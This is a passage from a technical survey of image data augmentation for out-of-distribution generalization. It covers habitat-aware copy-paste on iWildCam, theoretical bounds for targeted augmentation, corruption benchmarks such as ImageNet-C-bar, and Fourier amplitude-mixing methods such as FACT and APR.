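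MixUp and CutMix both lowered the score on iWildCam, and CutMix also lowered it on Camelyon17. Gao and colleagues suggest that mixing distorts useful features, for example by blending the shapes of different cells. This would explain the CutMix result on Camelyon17's tissue images, but MixUp also blends cells and scored 4 points higher there than no augmentation. Neither difference is much larger than the standard errors. Mixing doesn't always hurt on new domains. *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), a competition entry, found that the most effective combination it tested was RandAugment, CutMix, MixUp and softened labels.

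Other work on tissue supports stain augmentation. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) tested it alongside many domain generalization algorithms in 1,260 experiments on mitotic figures, leaving out one domain at a time. Stain augmentation performed considerably better than plain training. Generic and designed methods are less distinct in practice than in the table. According to *MorphGen* (2025), Faryna and colleagues adapted RandAugment to tissue by adding relevant operations and removing unrealistic ones. They found that both hand-chosen and automatically chosen augmentation could be competitive.

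### What habitat is worth

Gao and colleagues tested whether keeping the robust features mattered by removing the selective part of two of their augmentations. The modified versions pasted animals onto empty frames from any training camera and overlaid bird calls on recordings from any region.

| Training | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | BirdCalls ID | BirdCalls OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
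| Paste anywhere | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Paste onto a matching background | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

Pasting onto any background lowered scores by 1.8 points on new cameras and 4.1 on new microphones. If elephants appear in front of forest as often as savanna, the network learns that the background is unrelated to the species, so it can't use the background to help identify an animal that is hard to see. The loss is larger for birds, probably because the three regions have almost no species in common, so knowing the region rules out most of the 31 species.

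Pasting animals onto any background still did better than RandAugment on iWildCam. Varying the background accounted for 4.5 of the full method's 6.3-point gain, and choosing suitable backgrounds added the other 1.8. Someone who has masks but doesn't know the animals' habitats could get most of the benefit.

### Effective robustness

An augmentation can raise the OOD score simply by making the classifier better in general. Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for ordinary models on iWildCam, ID and OOD scores lie close to a straight line, so a model that does better on familiar cameras also does better on new ones by a predictable amount. Effective robustness is how much higher a model scores on new cameras than this line predicts from its ID score.

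RandAugment and the other generic augmentations moved models along the line, while Copy-Paste (Same Y) moved them above it. On BirdCalls, which has no such line, noise reduction and the designed augmentation had nearly the same ID score (75.4 and 75.6), but the designed one scored 6 points higher on new microphones.

A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. The invariance methods also lie above the line on iWildCam, mainly because their scores on familiar cameras are so low. DeepCORAL scored 42.4 on familiar cameras and 30.3 on new ones, compared with 46.5 and 30.2 for no augmentation, so it narrowed the gap almost entirely by scoring lower on familiar cameras. Pasting onto matching backgrounds scores higher than pasting anywhere on both kinds of camera, even though its gap is larger (13.7 points against 12.4).

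### Theorems for the three kinds of augmentation

Gao and colleagues also analyzed three kinds of augmentation in their linear model, each of which replaces some features with random values. A generic augmentation replaces the noise features, a targeted augmentation replaces the spurious domain features, and a domain-invariant augmentation replaces both the spurious and the robust domain features.

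The earlier example with two cameras and a fallen log shows the difference. Plain training gives an error of 0.55 on new cameras. Randomizing the log leaves only habitat to learn from, and the error falls to 0.09. Randomizing the habitat as well leaves nothing to learn from, so the predictor does best by always answering zero, and the error rises to 1.

In the general model, we can work out the cost one direction at a time. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the training domains' attributes along some direction. The true variance over all domains is $\tau^2$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error with which an image shows an attribute. The excess error from that direction is

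$$\frac{\sigma^4(\tau^2-\lambda)^2}{(\sigma^2+\tau^2)(\lambda+\sigma^2)^2}\,(u\cdot\beta)^2,$$

where $(u\cdot\beta)^2$ is the share of the true weights that lies in that direction. The cost is zero when the training domains vary exactly as much as domains in general. When they don't vary at all, $\lambda=0$ and the expression becomes the cost of a missing direction in Theorem 1. Five attributes need far fewer cameras to show their true variance than 505 do, which is why removing the 500 spurious ones helps.

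With $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, all the theorems share the factor

$$C=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

The lower bound in Theorem 1, for $D$ training domains and $p_{\text{dom}}$ domain attributes, is $C(1-D/p_{\text{dom}})$, and a corollary gives the same bound for generic augmentation. Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for targeted augmentation. In its more general form, with one free constant set to 1, it uses the quantity

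$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D}},$$

where $p_{\text{robust}}$ is the number of robust attributes. If $\gamma^2>1$ and there are enough domains to make $\eta$ less than 1, the expected excess error is at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{\eta^2}{(1+\gamma^2(1-\eta))^2}\right).$$

This shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln D/D$ and doesn't depend on the number of spurious attributes. With domain-invariant augmentation, the expected excess error is exactly $C$ for any number of domains, because the predictor never uses the robust attributes (Theorem 4).

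The next table shows the values these formulas give in the same simulated setting ($\gamma^2=10$, 5 robust and 500 spurious attributes), again as multiples of the irreducible error due to feature noise.

| Training domains | None or generic | Targeted | Domain-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | at least 9.8 | no bound | 10 |
| 243 | at least 5.2 | at most 0.35 | 10 |
| 400 | at least 2.1 | at most 0.13 | 10 |

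With 9 domains, the number in BirdCalls, $\eta$ is greater than 1 and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. It first applies at 108 domains.

Theorem 3 combines the two bounds to show when targeted augmentation must beat plain training on average. The robust attributes have to be few enough,

$$p_{\text{robust}}<\frac{p_{\text{dom}}}{\ln(2p_{\text{dom}})}\cdot\frac{1}{4\left(1+\gamma^4/(\gamma^2-1)^2\right)},$$

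and the number of domains has to lie in the range

$$\frac{4\gamma^4}{(\gamma^2-1)^2}\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(2p_{\text{dom}})<D<p_{\text{dom}}-4(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(2p_{\text{dom}}).$$

In the same setting, the first condition allows up to 8 robust attributes, and the second allows 240 to 311 domains. These limits come from simplifications in the proof. In the simulations, targeted augmentation also had a clear advantage outside this range.

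### When generic augmentation helps

The theorems assume unlimited images from each domain. Generic augmentation can't help in that case, because the network has already learned that the noise features are irrelevant. In simulations with 100,000 examples, generic augmentation also made no difference.

With only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error on new domains. A model with few examples and many noise features can memorize images by their noise, such as which way each animal faces, and randomizing the noise prevents this. But the error fell only slowly as domains were added, and it stayed well above the error with targeted augmentation until there were about 1,000 domains. Domain-invariant augmentation also helped when there were few examples and few domains, but it fell behind the others as domains were added.

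Gao and colleagues see the same effect in RandAugment's gains on real data. But RandAugment may not be generic in the model's sense, because it changes contrast and color, which are among the things that differ between hospitals. The two best generic methods on BirdCalls also alter background noise, which differs between microphones. Such methods may have helped because they happened to randomize some spurious features, and the experiments don't separate this from the benefit of more varied examples.

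The linear model also conflicts with one real result. It implies that, with unlimited data, removing all domain information is never better than doing nothing, yet pasting animals onto any background raised the iWildCam score from 30.2 to 34.7. Part of the reason may be that real data are limited and that some photographs kept their original background. A more basic reason is probably that the linear model learns the object features perfectly whatever the background contains. A real network may learn too little about the animal if the background is enough to classify most training photographs, and changing the background then pushes it to learn more. The theory omits this benefit, so it probably makes domain-invariant augmentation look worse than it is.

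### Similarity to the test images

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers a different account of why augmentations help. Networks trained with shifts, rotations and similar operations did much better on motion blur, although none had trained on blur, while color operations gave no gain. The training method overlaid several altered copies of an image, which look like motion blur when they are slightly out of place.

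They measure such resemblance with the minimal sample distance. For an image operation $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. If $a$ is one random sample from an augmentation and $c$ one from a corruption, the distance is

$$d=\min_a\,\bigl\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\bigr\rVert .$$

It measures how close the nearest of 100,000 augmentation samples comes to the average corruption. The group uses the nearest sample rather than the average one because a few relevant examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images fell almost to zero.

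They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for all of the 15 corruptions except brightness and two others.

If resemblance matters this much, a method could do well on ImageNet-C without being robust to other kinds of damage. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, matches ImageNet-C in overall difficulty for a network with basic training. The table shows how many points each augmentation took off the error rate.

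| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of the image, lost almost all of its benefit on the new corruptions. AutoAugment, AugMix and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of theirs, while training on stylized images kept only a third. Several models that owed their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

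This account fits much of the evidence from real domains. Stain jitter makes slides look as if they came from another laboratory, and copy-paste makes photographs look as if they came from another camera. It also explains RandAugment's 10-point gain on Camelyon17, if some of its color changes resemble a change of stain. But resemblance can't explain the habitat experiment. Pasting animals onto any background uses all the backgrounds that the selective method uses, plus others, so its nearest sample should be at least as close to a new camera's photographs, yet it scored lower. The selective method worked better because it kept the right animals with the right backgrounds, and the distance doesn't account for labels. An augmentation seems to need both to resemble the new domains and to preserve the link between the robust features and the class.

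### Generated images

Image generators might supply this resemblance without anyone writing a special program. Most of these methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to add some noise to a real photograph and let the generator remove it, guided by a text prompt. Adding more noise makes the result differ more from the original, which increases variety but risks changing the class. Generators also do poorly on specialized classes, such as a particular type of white blood cell, unless someone first trains them on examples.

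*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that a method called ALIA improved on training with the original iWildCam data alone by 17%. ALIA also beat CutMix, RandAugment and even the addition of an equal number of real photographs. However, *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes ALIA as starting by captioning example images from the test distribution and condensing the captions into prompts. Copy-paste had no such examples, so the 17% isn't evidence that generated images are better than copy-paste.

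Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested whether a generator can imitate a shift from a description. They wanted to detect camouflaged military vehicles, but their 360 training photographs showed only vehicles without camouflage. They used two image-editing models to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage to these photographs. Average precision on real photographs rose by up to 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, more than it did when they covered parts of the vehicle with black bars. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder to imitate because it is rare in the generators' training data. The gain was 4.4 points, after the group adapted a generator using 14 pairs of images made from real camouflaged vehicles.

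These results support the idea that closer resemblance helps, although the task was detection, not plain classification. They also show that using a generator still requires knowledge about the dataset, since someone had to know that the new vehicles would be camouflaged and describe how. In pathology, generated images haven't replaced the older methods. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Latent Diffusion for Pathology Image Classification* (2026) applies stain augmentation to both its generated and real images.

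Generated images that merely resemble the training set do much less for robustness. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) compares them with generic augmentations on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent on undamaged images, on the usual 15 corruptions, and on a set of corruptions unlike those 15, made the same way as ImageNet-C-bar.

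| Training | Undamaged | Usual corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| Generated images | 80.3 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| MixUp and CutMix | 82.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| Generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.4 | 71.1 | 61.6 |

TrivialAugment, which applies simple operations chosen at random, raised accuracy on the usual corruptions by 17 points, while the generated images raised it by 3. Style transfer, which repaints an image with the colors and textures of a painting, made the generated images more useful, even though it made them less similar to the real ones by a standard measure. Siedel and colleagues suggest that it replaces the generator's unrealistic textures but keeps its more accurate shapes. MixUp and CutMix helped when added to basic training but lowered accuracy on the usual corruptions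 by 2.5 points when added to the full combination.

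## How does mixing amplitude spectra work, and what did it achieve?

Amplitude mixing gives a training image part of another image's amplitude spectrum but keeps the training image's original phase. In the best-known test, on the four styles of PACS, it raised average accuracy on unseen styles from 79.9% to 83.4%, and nearly all of the gain came from paintings and sketches. It needs no masks, stain matrices or other knowledge of the dataset. The method depends on the assumption that amplitude carries an image's style and phase carries its content, which is only partly true.

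### Fourier Domain Adaptation

Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, trained a network on labeled images from a video game and tested it on photographs of real streets. The task was semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They had unlabeled photographs to train with, so this was domain adaptation. Their method, Fourier Domain Adaptation, changes each game image as follows:

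1. Pick a street photograph at random and compute the amplitude and phase of both images, one color channel at a time.
2. Replace the game image's amplitudes with the photograph's inside a small rectangle at the center of the spectrum, where the low frequencies are.
3. Combine the result with the game image's own phase and apply the inverse transform.
4. Train on the new image with the game image's labels.

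With $x^s$ for the game image, $x^t$ for the photograph, $A$ for amplitude and $P$ for phase, the new image is

$$x^{s\to t}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\left[M_\beta A(x^t)+(1-M_\beta)A(x^s)\right]e^{\,iP(x^s)}\right).$$

The mask $M_\beta$ is 1 for frequencies within $\beta H$ rows and $\beta W$ columns of the center and 0 elsewhere. At $\beta=0.09$, this rectangle spans 18% of the spectrum's height and width, so it contains about 3% of all frequencies. Larger rectangles make the game image look more like the photograph but add visible artifacts, so Yang and Soatto kept $\beta$ at 0.15 or below.

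The score was the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area labelled as that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the area labelled as that class in either, and the results are averaged over classes. A single network scored between 44.6 and 45.0 for $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, so the size of the rectangle hardly mattered. CyCADA, which trains extra networks to translate images from one domain to the other, scored 42.7.

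The swap is simple and evidently useful, but it accounts for only part of the paper's main result, 50.45. Yang and Soatto also averaged the predictions of three networks with different values of $\beta$, which gave 46.8, and then retrained the networks twice on their own confident predictions.

### Mixing whole spectra between training images

In domain generalization there are no test-domain images from which to borrow amplitudes. Xu and colleagues therefore take them from other training images. They also blend the two spectra instead of replacing one with the other, and they do so at every frequency. For an image $x$ and a randomly chosen partner $x'$,

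$$\hat{A}=(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(x'),\qquad \hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\hat{A}\,e^{\,+iP(x)}\right).$$

The method draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and a maximum $\eta$, which was 1 for PACS and Digits-DG and 0.2 for Office-Home. The new image keeps the label of $x$, whereas MixUp averages the two labels. Xu and colleagues print a minus sign in the exponent, presumably by mistake, since the inverse transform would then return the picture rotated by 180°.

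Two rows of four pixels show what each operation does. The first row, [0, 4, 0, 0], is a spike. The second, [4, 2, 0, 2], is a softer spike centered on the first pixel, since the last pixel counts as the first pixel's neighbor. Every row in the table uses the phases of the first row (0°, −90°, 180° and 90°), except the second row and the pixel mix.

| Operation | Amplitudes at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Resulting row |
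|---|---|---|
| First row, unchanged | 4, 4, 4, 4 | [0, 4, 0, 0] |
| Second row, unchanged | 8, 4, 0, 4 | [4, 2, 0, 2] |
| Swap at k = 0 only | 8, 4, 4, 4 | [1, 5, 1, 1] |
| Swap at every frequency | 8, 4, 0, 4 | [2, 4, 2, 0] |
| Amplitude mixing, half and half | 6, 4, 2, 4 | [1, 4, 1, 0] |
| Pixel mixing, half and half | 6, 2.8, 2, 2.8 | [2, 3, 0, 1] |

Swapping only the lowest frequency, as Fourier Domain Adaptation does with a very small rectangle, makes the first row brighter and changes nothing else. Amplitude mixing returns a softer spike in the same place. It takes the second row's softness but not its position. In the pixel mix, the second row's content intrudes, and its spike shows up at the first pixel. (With the minus sign, amplitude mixing would return [1, 0, 1, 4], with the spike on the wrong side.)

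The result of amplitude mixing, [1, 4, 1, 0], is also the average of [0, 4, 0, 0] and [2, 4, 2, 0]. This holds for images in general, because the inverse transform of a sum is the sum of the inverse transforms. Amplitude mixing is therefore equivalent to mixing the pixels of an image with those of its fully swapped version, so it changes the image less than a full swap does.

### The teacher network

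Xu and colleagues call their whole method FACT, short for Fourier Augmented Co-Teacher. The co-teacher is a second copy of the network whose weights follow those of the first, the student, with a delay. After each training step, the teacher keeps 99.95% of its old weights and takes the remaining 0.05% from the student. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{original}}+L_{\text{mixed}}+c\,(L_{\text{m}\to\text{o}}+L_{\text{o}\to\text{m}}).$$

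The first two terms are the usual penalties for wrong answers on the original and the mixed image. $L_{\text{m}\to\text{o}}$ penalizes the student when its prediction for the mixed image differs from the teacher's prediction for the original, and $L_{\text{o}\to\text{m}}$ does the same with the two images swapped. The weight $c$ was 2 on PACS and Digits-DG and 200 on Office-Home.

Without this addition, a network could label both images correctly but give them different probabilities for the wrong classes. For example, it could rate a horse as more like a giraffe in one image and more like a house in the other. The teacher can also be used without Fourier methods, to compare two versions of an image that differ only in cropping, flipping and color.

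### Results on PACS

The scores below are accuracy percentages for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, averaged over three runs. Each column shows results on a style the network didn't train on. All versions, including the baseline, also used random crops, flips and color changes.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.63 | 76.77 | 95.85 | 69.50 | 79.94 |
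| Teacher consistency alone | 82.68 | 78.06 | 95.35 | 74.76 | 82.71 |
| Low-frequency swap | 82.00 | 76.19 | 93.89 | 77.27 | 82.34 |
| Full swap | 83.50 | 76.07 | 94.49 | 77.13 | 82.80 |
| Amplitude mixing | 83.90 | 76.95 | 95.55 | 77.36 | 83.44 |
| Amplitude mixing and teacher (FACT) | 85.37 | 78.38 | 95.15 | 79.15 | 84.51 |

Amplitude mixing alone added 3.5 points on average, and the teacher alone added 2.8. FACT combines them and added 4.6, so their benefits partly overlap, and the teacher alone gave more than half of the gain without any Fourier transform.

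Mixing did slightly better than either kind of swap. Xu and colleagues suggest that a low-frequency swap lets the network keep relying on amplitudes at the other frequencies, while a full swap produces images that are too strange to learn from easily. The differences are small given that there were only three runs, particularly on sketches, where the full swap had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. They are clearer when each method is combined with the teacher. The low-frequency swap then scored 82.67, the full swap 83.39 and mixing 84.51.

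Every method in the table lowered accuracy on photographs a little. Mixing alone lowered it by 0.3 points and FACT by 0.7, or 0.9 with a larger ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues think photographs contain useful fine detail that the network learns to ignore. The baseline also has an advantage on photographs because it was pretrained on them, and training on altered images may reduce that advantage.

The gains depended heavily on the dataset. On Digits-DG, FACT scored 81.5% against 73.7% for the baseline, but the baseline figure comes from another group's earlier paper, so other differences in training may have contributed. On Office-Home, whose domains are more alike, it scored 66.56% against 64.72%, and mixing alone accounted for only 0.5 points of that 1.8-point gain. At full strength ($\eta=1$), which was the best setting on PACS, FACT's Office-Home score dropped to 64.56%, just below the baseline.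 So although the method doesn't require knowing what the shift is, it needs some tuning to the size of the shift.

### What the partner image contributes

In FACT, mixing in amplitude spectra from other domains' images helped no more than mixing in spectra from the same domain. Accuracy was 84.17% with partners from other domains, 84.31% with partners from the same domain and 84.51% with partners chosen freely. This suggests that amplitude mixing doesn't work by showing the network other domains' styles, since partners from other domains should then have helped more.

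A partner image may not be necessary. Xu and colleagues also tried multiplying each amplitude by $1+n$, where $n$ is random noise. This scored 83.40% at the best of five noise strengths, practically the same as mixing, and between 82.1% and 83.3% at the other four. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making amplitudes unreliable, regardless of what replaces them.

Noise, however, was better on sketches (80.2% against 77.4%), and mixing was better on paintings (83.9% against 80.7%). Real amplitude spectra may better imitate how a painting differs from a photograph, while sketches may be so unlike the other domains that any strong disturbance helps. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

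### Training on phase alone

Xu and colleagues tested whether phase contains what a classifier needs by setting every amplitude to the same constant and training networks on the resulting images. They trained each network from random weights on a single PACS style and compared it with one trained on ordinary images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Tested on photo | Tested on art | Tested on cartoon | Tested on sketch |
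|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | −4.7 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Art | −5.4 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +15.9 |
| Cartoon | −11.5 | +0.3 | −4.1 | +18.6 |
| Sketch | +10.7 | +14.6 | +21.3 | −1.1 |

Phase-only training did better in 10 of the 12 pairs where the training and test styles differ. In both exceptions, the model was trained on art or cartoons and tested on photographs. Most of the large gains came when sketches were used for training or testing.

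Phase-only photographs look like line drawings, which could explain the sketch results even if phase isn't what carries an image's meaning. Xu and colleagues found that their phase-only images had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the output of a standard edge detector, where 1 means the same pattern. A network trained on phase-only paintings has therefore in effect practiced on drawings, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of keeping phase from the benefit of emphasizing edges.

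They also trained networks on amplitude-only images, which lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 cases, by 14 to 22 points when the training and test styles were the same. They conclude that amplitude contains hardly any meaningful information about the class. But the table reports only changes in accuracy, so a network that lost 14 points might still have been well above the 14% or so expected from guessing among seven classes.

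Removing amplitude altogether was also less effective than mixing it. In Xu and colleagues' main PACS experiment, augmenting with phase-only images gave an average accuracy of 82.07%, compared with 83.44% for mixing.

### Why varying amplitudes shrinks their weights

Xu and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for the method. Let a network turn an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, and let the last layer combine them with weights $W$. An augmentation $g$ makes the features vary around an average $\bar h$. The expected loss is then approximately

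$$\ell(W^\top\bar h,\,y)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\Delta^\top H\Delta\right],\qquad \Delta=W^\top\!\left(\bar h-h(g(x))\right),$$

where $y$ is the label and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the usual classification loss, $H$ never makes the second term negative, so that term acts as a penalty. It grows with the variance of each feature and with the square of its weight. Training can reduce the penalty by putting less weight on the features that vary most.

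They then assume that some features $h_p$ come from phase and others $h_a$ from amplitude, with

$$|h_p(g(x))-h_p(x)|<\zeta,\qquad |h_a(g(x))-h_a(x)|>\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\ge\zeta,$$

for a small $\zeta$. Amplitude mixing leaves phase alone, so the amplitude features vary more and lose weight.

The earlier example of the two cameras shows the size of this effect. Suppose that one phase feature and one amplitude feature each measure the target with an error of variance 0.1, and that augmentation adds further random variation to the amplitude feature only. Linear regression then gives these weights:

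| Variance added to amplitude feature | Weight on phase feature | Weight on amplitude feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The amplitude feature loses most of its weight, but not all, because the penalty competes with the first term of the loss, which still rewards useful information. Xu and colleagues instead write that the weight goes to zero.

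The assumption about features is harder to defend, because a network computes its features from pixels, and every pixel depends on both amplitude and phase. In the four-pixel example, mixing changes the spike from [0, 4, 0, 0] to [1, 4, 1, 0] without changing the phases. An edge detector that subtracts the first pixel from the second gives 4 before mixing and 3 after, while total brightness goes from 4 to 6. The brightness feature changes more, as it must for the argument to hold, but the edge feature changes too.

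The argument also gives no way to tell which amplitude features are spurious. Amplitude mixing would reduce the weight a classifier puts on the golden color of savanna just as much as on the color of a tissue stain. In Gao and colleagues' terms, it is a targeted augmentation only if the amplitude features it disturbs happen to be spurious. Otherwise it is closer to a domain-invariant one.

### Amplitude-phase recombination

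Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, applied full swaps to damaged photographs rather than new domains. In their opening example, they gave a photograph of a revolver the amplitude spectrum of a jigsaw puzzle, and the network classified it as a jigsaw puzzle, though a person can still see the revolver. The network also switched the labels of paired small photographs from CIFAR-10, such as an airplane and a frog, when their amplitude spectra were swapped.

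They take this as evidence that networks rely on amplitude where people rely on phase. But the examples were selected, so they don't show how often the network follows the amplitude. The jigsaw puzzle is also a special case because its interlocking pieces form a regular texture. Oppenheim and Lim had already found that phase alone is insufficient when the amplitude spectrum has pronounced peaks.

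The augmentation has two versions. APR-P combines the phase of one training image with the whole amplitude spectrum of another and keeps the first image's label. APR-S makes two randomly altered copies of a single image, using operations such as rotation, and combines the phase of one with the amplitude of the other. APR-SP uses both versions. The CIFAR figures below are error rates averaged over four architectures. The ImageNet-C figures are error rates for a ResNet-50, scaled so that AlexNet, an old network, scores 100. Lower is better for all of these figures.

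| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 55.6 | 80.6 |
| MixUp | 23.5 | 52.6 | – |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 | 68.4 |
| APR-P | 19.7 | 46.6 | 69.3 |
| APR-S | 12.2 | 36.8 | 70.5 |
| APR-SP | 10.0 | 33.9 | 65.0 |

APR-S borrows its operations from AugMix and performs about as well, slightly better on the CIFAR sets and slightly worse on ImageNet-C. Swapping spectra between versions of one image therefore seems roughly as effective as blending the versions, as AugMix does. Swapping between different images helps further, since Chen and colleagues got their best results with both kinds of swap. Adding their method to DeepAugment lowered its ImageNet-C error score from 63.1 to 57.5. Error on undamaged ImageNet photographs rose only from 23.9% to 24.4%.

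APR-P also avoided the trade-off between noise and fog that Yin and colleagues found with noise training. It lowered the ImageNet-C error score from 79 to 64 for Gaussian noise, from 75 to 55 for fog and from 79 to 58 for contrast. The contrast result makes sense because changing contrast affects only the amplitudes, and training on swapped images teaches the network to ignore such changes. The score for zoom blur rose from 80 to 81. Zoom blur overlays copies of the picture at several magnifications, which moves its edges and so changes the phases as well as the amplitudes.

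To test whether a recombined image should keep the label of its phase, Chen and colleagues added a second output layer to a ResNet-18 and trained it to identify the image that supplied the amplitude. They varied the weight of each output in training and in the final prediction. Accuracy rose as the phase output was given more weight, especially on CIFAR-10-C. This is good evidence for keeping the phase label, but weaker evidence that amplitude is irrelevant to the class.

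### Semantic-aware mixup

Xu and Tian (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization*, let the labels and domains of the two images decide what to mix. Their rule tries to avoid changing content and style too much at once:

| Domains of the two images | Labels | Mix amplitude? | Mix phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | no | yes |
| Same | Different | no | yes |
| Different | Same | yes | yes |
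| Different | Different | yes | no |

When the method mixes phases, it averages the two labels as MixUp does. For pairs that differ in both domain and label, the mixed image keeps its original label according to the text, but the accompanying formula averages the labels, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

Averaging phases is also less straightforward than averaging amplitudes, because phases are angles. Phases of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, but their arithmetic average is 0°, which puts the wave's light bands near where both images had dark ones. Xu and Tian use this arithmetic average. Their illustrations show that mixing the phases of unrelated images produces a confused picture.

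With a ResNet-50 on PACS, semantic-aware mixup averaged 88.55% accuracy. Xu and Tian list 87.88% for FACT, while the original FACT paper reports 88.15%. Semantic-aware mixup beat FACT by 0.2 points on Office-Home and 0.6 on Digits-DG. Changing one entry of the rule at a time gave PACS scores between 87.75% and 88.32%. Mixing phases between images that differ in both domain and label gave the worst score, as the rule would predict.

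These versions differ by at most 0.8 points, and the results for single styles vary by up to 0.7 points between runs, so the differences can't establish which entries matter. For example, Xu and Tian found that mixing amplitudes within a domain slightly reduced accuracy, while in the FACT experiments it did about as well as any other choice.

### Is phase meaning and amplitude style?

These methods all assume that the phase of an image's Fourier transform contains the class information and the amplitude contains the domain information, though both assumptions have exceptions.

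Amplitude can determine the class. The rows [4, 1, 0, 1] and [4, 0, 0, 0] have the same phases and differ only in amplitude. If they belonged to different classes, a full amplitude swap would turn one into the other but keep the original label, which would now be wrong. The same problem arises in signals that repeat. *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization* (2022) rebuilt two recordings of walking from their own phases and a shared amplitude spectrum, and both lost some of the rhythm that identifies walking.

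Color is a more common case. Saito and Hotta (2025), in *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information*, added FACT to a segmentation model built on DINOv2, trained it on the video game images and tested it on three collections of street photographs. Adding FACT lowered the average score from 64.18 to 63.23. They suspect the altered colors caused the drop, because grass and sidewalk have similar shapes in a street scene and differ mainly in color.

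Phase can also reveal the domain. Saito and Hotta passed 300 game images and 300 ImageNet photographs through a pretrained network and found each image's nearest neighbor in the network's representation. The neighbor came from the other collection for 19% of amplitude-only images and 10% of phase-only images, compared with about half if the two collections were thoroughly mixed. The phase-only images were therefore easier to tell apart by source.

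However, this test doesn't isolate style. The game shows streets, and ImageNet shows everything from dogs to teapots, so neighbors might come from the same collection because they show similar things. A better test would compare two domains with the same contents. Still, the conclusion must be right in at least one case. The exact layout of trees and rocks behind an animal is a spurious domain feature that depends largely on phase, so amplitude mixing leaves it in place.

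Corruption can change an image's phase as well as its amplitude. Strong noise does this at high frequencies, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim that common corruptions have little influence on phase. If an image's wave has amplitude 1 and phase 0°, and noise adds a wave of the same frequency with amplitude 3 and phase 90°, the sum has a phase of about 72°. Photographs have little amplitude at high frequencies, so even moderate noise can scramble the phases there.

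*Phase Matching for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) offers a mathematical reason for expecting phase to be more stable than amplitude. It assumes that the real and imaginary parts of each Fourier coefficient follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Amplitudes can then grow without limit from one domain to another, while phases stay within a fixed range. But phases can still change a lot within that range, by up to 180°. If the two parts are also independent with equal variance, every phase is equally likely in every domain and every class, so a single phase would be useless for classification. The information that identifies an object must then lie in how the phases of different waves relate to one another, which the assumption doesn't describe.

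Recent methods still rely on the same division between amplitude and phase. *SemAlign* (2026) trains on phase-only images and swaps in amplitudes from a stored collection, and *FOUND* (2025) uses FACT's amplitude mixing for object detection. Wang and colleagues also keep the phase, but use the classifier's gradients to guide the mixing at each frequency.

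## Can augmentation be aimed at the frequencies a model depends on?

Several methods measure which spatial frequencies a network responds to and change those most during training. They raise accuracy on new domains, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from targeting those frequencies, because strong changes made without any measurement produce much of the same gain. A network may also respond strongly to a frequency because it contains good evidence for the class, and the measurements don't distinguish this from harmful reliance.

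### Adding waves at every frequency

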